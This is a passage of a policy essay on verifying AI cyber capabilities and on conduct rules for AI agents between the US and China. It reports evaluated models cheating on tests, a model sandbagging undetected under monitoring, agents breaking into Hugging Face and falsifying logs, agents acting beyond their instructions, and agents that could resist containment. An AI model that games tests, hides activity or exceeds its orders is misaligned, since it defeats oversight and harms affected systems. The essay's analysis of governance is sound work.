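UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, to find out the most the models could do. The version ordinary users get blocks much of the work tested. A treaty would have to use results from tests without safeguards, because a government could build a model that had none. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

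A model's behaviour during a test can also make its score wrong. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that ran the test. AISI reads its test records by hand before publishing a result, so that a model does not get credit for a skill it lacks. A score that is too low may be harder to catch. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors noticing (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

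### Good enough for whom?

A developer deciding whether to release a model can tolerate most of these problems. It needs a yes-or-no answer about its own model, can test that model as thoroughly as it likes, and has less to gain from fooling itself than a rival state would have from fooling it. If it sets its threshold too low, the result is mainly delay and unnecessary safeguards.

The tests are also precise enough for some coarse comparisons. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it 13 times in 20. If all three were equally capable, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Other results are similar. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of 41 tasks on average. A government could reasonably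 require a licence for any model that performs like the strongest ones.

Governments don't need a perfect metric of cyber capability to restrict access to models. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in the summer of 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Like the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, the directive did not limit what the government itself could hold.

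On a less favourable reading, a model's score still depends on which systems its testers chose, just as an exploit's value depends on the system it attacks. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at AISI's short tasks but only as good as the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges. It was four or seven months behind the best closed models, depending on the test. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite.

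Even the difficulty of a task is uncertain. Irregular labelled its challenges by expected difficulty, but Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard ones and only 30 per cent of the Medium ones. If specialists cannot reliably predict which systems will be difficult for a model, two states will have trouble agreeing on a set of systems that represents the world's infrastructure.

The argument that cyber capability cannot be measured is weaker for AI models than for exploits. Unlike an exploit, a model has a general ability that persists when the target changes, and tests can roughly measure it. Astra, for example, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three of Irregular's test suites. But a rough measurement that a company can use for its own decisions may still be useless to states that distrust each other.

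### What two rivals would need before they could cap a score

Two rival states would first have to agree on the test. The tasks would have to be new to every model, because a model that had trained on them would score too high, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. Yet both governments would want to inspect the tasks beforehand to check that they were fair, and either could then use them for training. An outside body could write new tasks for each round, if both sides trusted it. The two states would also have to agree on the budget, the tools and the number of attempts. AISI reports that government institutes running joint tests of AI agents had found in earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Those institutes were cooperating, and rival states would probably find it harder to agree on such details.

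The result would then have to be precise enough to establish a breach. Suppose a treaty banned any model that finishes a given range more than half the time. A model that finished 6 of 10 attempts might be well within the limit, since its true rate could be as low as 26 per cent. Even with 60 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent, so the accused state could still just about claim compliance. 600 successes in 1,000 attempts would be enough to establish a breach.

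The test would also have to predict success against defended systems. Otherwise, the cap would limit only how well a model performs in an exercise, and the danger would remain unknown. The test would need regular revision too, whereas an inspector would not expect to remeasure a missile's range after a month. Owners patch their systems, and models improve between official releases. For example, the later Mythos Preview was a newer version of the same model.

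A cap on each model's score would not limit how many copies a state ran. Extra copies of an exploit add little, but a thousand copies of a model can attack a thousand networks at once if the state has enough computers. Some laws use the computation used to train a model as a proxy for its capability, as the EU does with its threshold of 10^25 operations, but this doesn't count the computation a government uses to run the model.

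Access to the model is the hardest requirement to meet. UK AISI can switch off developers' safety filters because it is what it calls a "trusted testing partner", and a rival state's inspectors would not be one. AISI and CAISI could test Kimi K3 because its developer released it. A state could decline to submit a model that its military had trained in secret, and satellites would not show how well the model hacks. If the state agreed to a test, it could submit a weaker model or train the real one to do badly.

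An inspector could examine a model's weights to rule out a switch to a different model, but anyone who copied the weights would have the weapon. Malware presents the opposite problem, because showing it to an inspector may leave the owner unable to use it. A secure facility that both sides controlled might let inspectors run a model without copying it, but they would still need assurance that it was the strongest model the state had.

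Rivals would also have to consider models outside both governments' control. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A full run on "The Last Ones" cost an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that model got less far than Opus 4.6. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a cap set below the level of the best open models would bar governments from having capabilities that any criminal could obtain.

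## AI agents under rules of conduct: incidents and proposals

If rival states cannot limit how well their AI models hack, they can only set rules on how they use those models. The UN norms apply to an attack whatever tool the attacker uses, but they are worded for attacks that somebody decided to carry out. Norm (f) covers a state that "intentionally" damages critical infrastructure, and norm (c) covers one that "knowingly" lets others use its territory for wrongful acts. AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, have now broken into other people's systems without anyone deciding that they should.

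### A state with an AI tool

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state sponsored, had misused its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty organisations. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The researchers call the operation the first known large cyber campaign that an AI system mostly planned and carried out. QOSHE's *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), which reproduces the opening of a Foreign Affairs article, lists critical infrastructure among the targets.

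Existing rules can deal with a case like this because people wanted to spy and chose a tool to do it. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is the AI's share of the work, which is weak evidence of who was in charge. An officer who orders a raid is responsible for it even if he never leaves his desk. If Anthropic is right about the sponsor, the Chinese state intended the operation in the ordinary sense of the word.

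The campaign did not necessarily break a norm. Anthropic described espionage, and norm (f) covers only damage and impairment, so the campaign falls outside it for the same reason as Volt Typhoon. The same would be true if human spies had done the work.

Norm (c) applies in a less familiar way when an attacker rents a commercial model, because part of the attack then runs on the provider's computers, which may be in an otherwise uninvolved country. Anthropic noticed the campaign within about ten days, closed the accounts, warned the victims and worked with the authorities. If American officials had known about the accounts and let them stay open, the United States would have been in much the same position as Russia was over its ransomware gangs.

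### Agents that nobody sent

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent acting outside its instructions reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia later said the agent had breached a government health data portal, according to the American public broadcaster VOA.

The following month, during a test of cyber skills, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reports. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scoring them. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* takes the summer's incidents as evidence that safeguards on the most advanced models are still ineffective.

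Neither incident breaches norm (f), because the norm is addressed to states and no state conducted or knowingly supported what the agents did. OpenAI didn't intend the break-in either. Its staff wanted a test result but had not asked the agents to break in to get it. Hugging Face may not be critical infrastructure in any case.

Norm (c) fits the case little better. On a strict reading it does not apply, because only a state can commit an "internationally wrongful" act and these were a company's accidents. Governments have not always read it so strictly, as President Biden's complaint about the Colonial Pipeline gang shows, but even on a looser reading the American government would have had to know about the attack. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July,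 a week after the attack ended, and the American government could hardly have known sooner.

Norm (c) becomes useful once a state has been notified. If Australia tells the United States that an American company's agent has intruded into a health portal, the United States should take reasonable steps to end the intrusion and can no longer claim that it didn't know.

Now suppose that the agents had belonged to a military cyber unit and, while training on a replica of a neighbouring country's power grid, had escaped the exercise and switched off the real grid, to their commander's surprise. Whether the unit's state had breached norm (f) would depend on how broadly "intentionally" is read, which remains unsettled. Until now, this ambiguity has mattered mostly for spillover from attacks that somebody ordered. With agents, it could determine whether the norm covers the main damage.

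### How far an instruction binds an agent

The commander's surprise is less of an excuse if he had reason to expect trouble. In 122 runs during July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet. These occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent, though with a sample of this size the true rate could be from about 4 to 15 per cent.

If each run of an agent with that record had an independent 8 per cent chance of an unsanctioned action, an operator who launched one agent would probably see no such action, but an operator who launched a hundred would almost certainly see at least one. Some legal systems allow a court to treat a result as intended if the person knew it was virtually certain to follow. By that standard, a government that released a hundred such agents could not easily claim that it did not intend any of them to exceed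 their orders.

This argument has limits. An unsanctioned action may be as trivial as looking something up on a public website, so 8 per cent is not a rate of attacks. A government might also foresee that some agent would misbehave without foreseeing that one would shut down a particular hospital. Finally, a careful military would not deploy the agents under test, though one in a hurry might.

### What the excuse does to deterrence

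An attacker can also pretend that its agent malfunctioned. In the earlier compliance example, a state that broke a rule faced a 0.8 chance of detection, a 0.5 chance that the attribution would be accepted and a loss of 10 from the response, so its expected loss was 4.

Suppose the accused state now admits that the agent was its own but says it ran out of control. If this persuades other governments half the time, and they then decline to respond, the probability of an accepted attribution that can still lead to a response falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The expected loss falls to 2. A state that would gain 3 from a breach used to comply but now breaches. To deter a state that would gain 5, the response would have to inflict a loss of more than 25, up from 12.5.

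| Change | Expected loss | State with a gain of 3 | State with a gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 | Complies | Breaches |
| Attribution halved | 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2 | Breaches | Breaches |
| Detection halved as well | 0.4 × 0.25 × 10 = 1 | Breaches | Breaches |
| Provider's logs partly restore attribution | 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2 | Complies | Breaches |
| Provider's logs improve on the original | 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6 | Complies | Complies |

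Attribution could become less likely even if nobody offers an excuse. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, on which about 17,000 people controlled nearly ninety agents each. They argue that responsibility for an act is much harder to trace when so few people control so many agents. The third row also allows for worse detection, because IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* predicts that attacks by agents will be far harder for defenders to spot than traditional ones.

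Logs could make it easier to establish who was behind an attack by an AI agent. Someone who rents a model leaves instructions on the computers of a company that has no wish to protect him, whereas a human hacker's employer does not normally hand over a record of what he was told to do. The company's records may show which accounts sent the instructions and whether the agent was told to attack or acted outside its instructions. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic learned enough to name a state sponsor. Logs can also clear a government of suspicion. If a break-in happened during a company's test, a record of that test is good evidence that no state ordered it.

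The logs have to be kept where the agent can't reach them, as the falsified logs at Hugging Face suggest. Other governments also have to believe the company that holds the logs, but if an American company accuses a state, that state will probably say the company is serving the US government.

The larger difficulty is that a state can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Suppose a state would gain 5 by using a rented model, at an expected loss of 5.6, and 4 by using an inferior model of its own, at an expected loss of 2. It would choose its own model. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, it may give up little by doing so. Logs are therefore likely to deter attackers who depend on other people's models, such as criminal gangs and states without much computing power, more than they deter the major powers.

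States could deal with the malfunction excuse more directly by agreeing that launching an agent is the intentional act, and that whoever launches it is responsible for what it does. English law similarly holds the keeper of a tiger liable for the harm it does, whether or not he intended it. If other governments accepted such a rule, claiming a malfunction would no longer excuse a state, and accepted attribution would return to 0.5. Governments that plan to use agents may dislike a rule under which a software fault puts them in breach, but it would give them a strong reason to test their agents first.

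### Proposals for new rules

Several proposals would add rules for AI. South Africa and Bangladesh suggested AI norms in the second UN working group, but the group adopted no new norms. Researchers in the United States and China have made more detailed proposals. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published theirs shortly before President Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposal. Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS published another in Foreign Affairs in April. According to Lara Translate's *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, a summary of the article, they want the United States and China to ban autonomous attacks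 on critical infrastructure, report major incidents and share tools for managing crises.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who would be bound | How a breach would show | Old weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa and Bangladesh | Depends on the final wording | All UN members, voluntarily | Through investigation after an attack | Attribution, and the need for consensus |
| Sisson | AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command or strategic infrastructure that no human initiated | US and China | In the attacker's own records | Verification |
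| Jiang | AI deciding alone to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command; protected sectors too | US and China | An attack may be visible, but the degree of human control is not | Definition, and proof of what happened inside the attacker's command |
| Rosen and Kraprayoon | Autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure | US and China | Through attribution after an attack | Prepositioning, and attackers outside the agreement |
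| US–China incident channel | Nothing | US and China | One side stays silent | No penalty for silence |

A UN norm on AI might forbid states from using AI in attacks, or from attacking other people's AI systems. A ban on using AI in attacks would add little to norm (f), which already covers a blackout however the attacker causes it. It would also require investigators to show that AI was involved. In Poland, they inferred AI's involvement in one program from odd features of its code, which a more careful attacker might have removed. A ban on attacking AI systems would protect something new, but each state would still have to decide which of its systems were important enough to count. Either norm would apply to many more countries than the other proposals, so it would have to satisfy many more of them.

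#### Who gives the order

Sisson's rule prohibits only those AI attacks on a rival's nuclear command systems that an agent begins by itself, whether because it has malfunctioned, exceeded its orders or fallen under someone else's control. It still allows a government to attack those systems with AI if a person decides to start the attack. She worries that the victim would struggle to tell an accidental attack from a deliberate one.

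The victim has the same trouble checking whether the rule was followed. Engineers can study the malware in a command network for months without learning whether a person or a program chose the target. That information is in the attacker's records, which the attacker will not share. In this respect Sisson's rule is harder to check than norm (f), because the harm that norm (f) prohibits is at least visible.

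The rule does have one advantage over norm (f). A government that had promised that humans would initiate every such attack would gain little by blaming its software, because either someone ordered the attack or the government failed to keep the control it had promised. Both would be embarrassing, so the rule may be worth having even though outsiders can't verify compliance.

The word "initiate" needs a more precise definition. Suppose a commander approves a three-month campaign against a rival's energy companies, and in the tenth week an agent picks a regional hospital's generator as the easiest way in. A human initiated this campaign, even though no human chose the hospital as a target. If the rule requires approval only at the start, a government could comply with it while letting the agent make nearly every important decision.

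Jiang calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" to address this problem. He fears that the two countries will use the same term for different amounts of autonomy. One might require a person to approve each attack, while the other might require only that a person could in theory stop it. At thousands of actions an hour, the second standard would provide very little control.

He would also protect named sectors, including energy, finance and health care. This would help the two countries avoid some of the problems that norm (f) has with infrastructure that no government has designated. But a list of sectors does not settle how much harm is too much, and it does not separate a bank's payment system from its website, since both are in the finance sector.

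His red line on nuclear weapons has the best prospects, because President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use them. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute regards this as an important point of agreement, though she sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals by Sisson and Jiang.

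#### Agents that wait

Rosen and Kraprayoon's proposed agreement would cover much more than nuclear command but would bind only two countries. According to the Lara Translate summary, they accept that criminals and other non-state groups will not comply and that attribution will become harder. A gang with a capable open-weight model could therefore start the crisis the two governments had promised to avoid, and each government would have to decide whether the other was behind it.

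A ban on attacks also does not solve the problem of prepositioning, because a dormant agent has not attacked anything. The Foreign Affairs article opens by warning of agents that lie dormant across critical sectors and later delete data on a large scale. Such agents are more dangerous than older implants, because older implants wait for an order, which a person can decide not to give. The Just Security article describes "agentic implants", small AI models or supporting software on a victim's machine that make tactical decisions without outside guidance.

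This suggests a rule missing from all these proposals, that states should not place software that can act on its own in each other's critical infrastructure. Investigators can't determine a government's intentions from an implant, but they can often examine whether its code can choose and carry out destructive actions without instructions. The victim would have grounds to complain before any harm was done. Intelligence services would object because, as the same article points out, such implants could also sift files on the spot and send back only the best ones. A narrower version could allow software that selects files and forbid software that can operate equipment. An intruder could get around the rule by keeping the model on its own computers, but the victim could then at least interrupt the connection.

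### What the two governments have agreed

At the Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House refers to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council has "AI incidents". President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the difference probably has no practical effect. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 noted that the White House document did not specify which agencies would run the channel or what kinds of incident it was for. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as subjects for it.

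The channel is the only one of these measures that suits an incident nobody intended. Jiang had suggested a military hotline through which a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a government might be able to say only that it was still investigating, perhaps for a week. That could still help if the other side believed it and didn't assume the worst.

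A better hotline would not help if Chinese officials did not answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer.

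Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, thinks the most likely trigger for a notification would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need to pass laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold is much higher than Triolo's, and the Medicare intrusion might meet only Triolo's.

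#### Shenzhen, November 2026

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their militaries had held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the AI dialogue would include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, as HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports.

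The meeting produced an understanding about human control, known mainly from a television interview. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the interview, he said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version is much broader. It would cover an agent's choice of which password to try, while the second might exclude every cyber operation short of an attack on a national grid.

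China's account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The passage, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), does not mention military operations. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

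Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change from September, when he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and he did not want to open up its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

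The incident channel had made little visible progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore a way for the two countries to notify each other, with its scope and operation still unclear. That is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel, which Bessent had repeated nine days before the meeting.

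The understanding is a conduct rule and does not limit either country's models. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to limit China's capability. On 16 November it extended its restrictions on advanced AI chips to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent saw no conflict between offering to discuss shared rules and restricting chips, but to China, the United States may appear to want both countries to follow conduct rules while only China's capability is limited.

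Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said before Shenzhen that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. So far he seems to be right. Still, the lack of inspectors is no reason to dismiss the understanding, since the nuclear agreement of 2024 had none either and gave Jiang something to build on.

### Whether conduct rules suit AI

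The first argument for conduct rules is that a ban is unlikely to succeed. Highly autonomous agents would be very valuable to states, and the Just Security article predicts that a blanket prohibition would fail, as efforts to reach a binding agreement on autonomous weapons have so far. Agents also have many defensive uses. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the US government promises to adopt agents that can scale both "network defense and disruption", and it would be hard to forbid disruption without affecting defense.

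A rule about targets avoids this difficulty. The article proposes that states affirm that existing norms on critical infrastructure and civilian targets apply equally to autonomous agents, and promise not to use agents against nuclear command systems. An affirmation would need no new list of forbidden software and would not go out of date with the next model. Governments might also agree to it, since it mostly repeats what they have said before. But it would carry over all the norms' existing gaps, including espionage and the dispute over sovereignty.

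#### Attacks that outrun the response

Critics can reply that such rules come too late when machines act in seconds. The coordinated sanctions for the attack on Poland's energy sector took six and a half months. Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue think Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. In a scenario Jiang describes, one country's defensive system responds automatically to suspicious activity, the other's treats the response as an attack, and retaliation follows before officials in either capital understand what has happened.

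The objection is weaker for deliberate attacks. However fast an agent works, the government that launches it usually has time beforehand to think, and can take into account a penalty that would come six months later. Machine speed mainly defeats rules that depend on someone stepping in during an attack, and it is most dangerous when nobody meant to start one.

Human hesitation has probably restrained cyber conflict. The Just Security article attributes the rarity of serious escalation partly to human operators, who calibrated their operations and could pause, redirect or abort them. Removing the operators removes that restraint, even if every government's intentions stay the same.

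Requiring a human decision for every action would be a poor remedy. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper, notes that energy networks need automated containment during an attack because even seconds of disruption can cause outages. It proposes limits on autonomy, fixed points at which a human must intervene, auditable records, and coordination across borders. A natural point for human intervention is the edge of the defender's own network. A program could isolate its owner's substation without asking anyone, but it would need a person's approval before it touched a computer abroad. That would break the chain in Jiang's example at the second step, though it would also let some attackers get away.

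An agent may be harder to stop than to approve. Dubber and Lazar, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that military agents can resist containment as no physical weapon can, because they can copy and embed themselves throughout networks. If so, a government that agreed to a ceasefire might be unable to honor it. It could build in a way to shut the agents down, but a rival might find and use it, and the agents are meant to get past that kind of control. Dubber and Lazar put more weight on preventing the spread of such agents, on defensive AI, and on what they call analogue resilience, which presumably includes keeping a waterworks able to run without its computers.

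#### Duties on developers

Since governments may learn of an agent's actions only from the company that runs it, a conduct rule for states probably needs to be combined with duties on developers. Norm (c) makes this more pressing because it applies to what a state "knowingly" allows, so a government that asks its companies no questions is safer from blame than one that requires them to report. A legal duty to report incidents within, say, 48 hours would remove much of that advantage. It would also give governments information to share through the US–China channel.

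Reporting alone would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI took a week to recognise that the agents were its own. Developers would also have to isolate tests from the internet and store logs where the agents cannot reach them. IAPS suggests identifiers for agents in critical infrastructure. Criminals would not identify their agents truthfully, but a power station could block any agent without an identifier.

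A government could apply these duties most strictly to the models that score highest on cyber tests. Companies will object to publishing their failures, and governments will object to sharing them with a rival. Triolo thinks whether the US–China channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Someone who receives a report that an agent got into a particular system, for instance, may also learn that the system is easy to enter.

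The duties would also not cover some of the most important agents. A company in one country cannot supervise what strangers do with an open-weight model they have downloaded, and regulators are unlikely to receive incident reports from a foreign army. For the American government's own operations, the Just Security article recommends that a senior official authorise each high-risk use of a highly autonomous agent and that someone document the risks beforehand, much as covert action already requires. The Chinese government would never see those documents, but an official who has signed one will find it harder to tell his own government afterwards that the agent acted alone.
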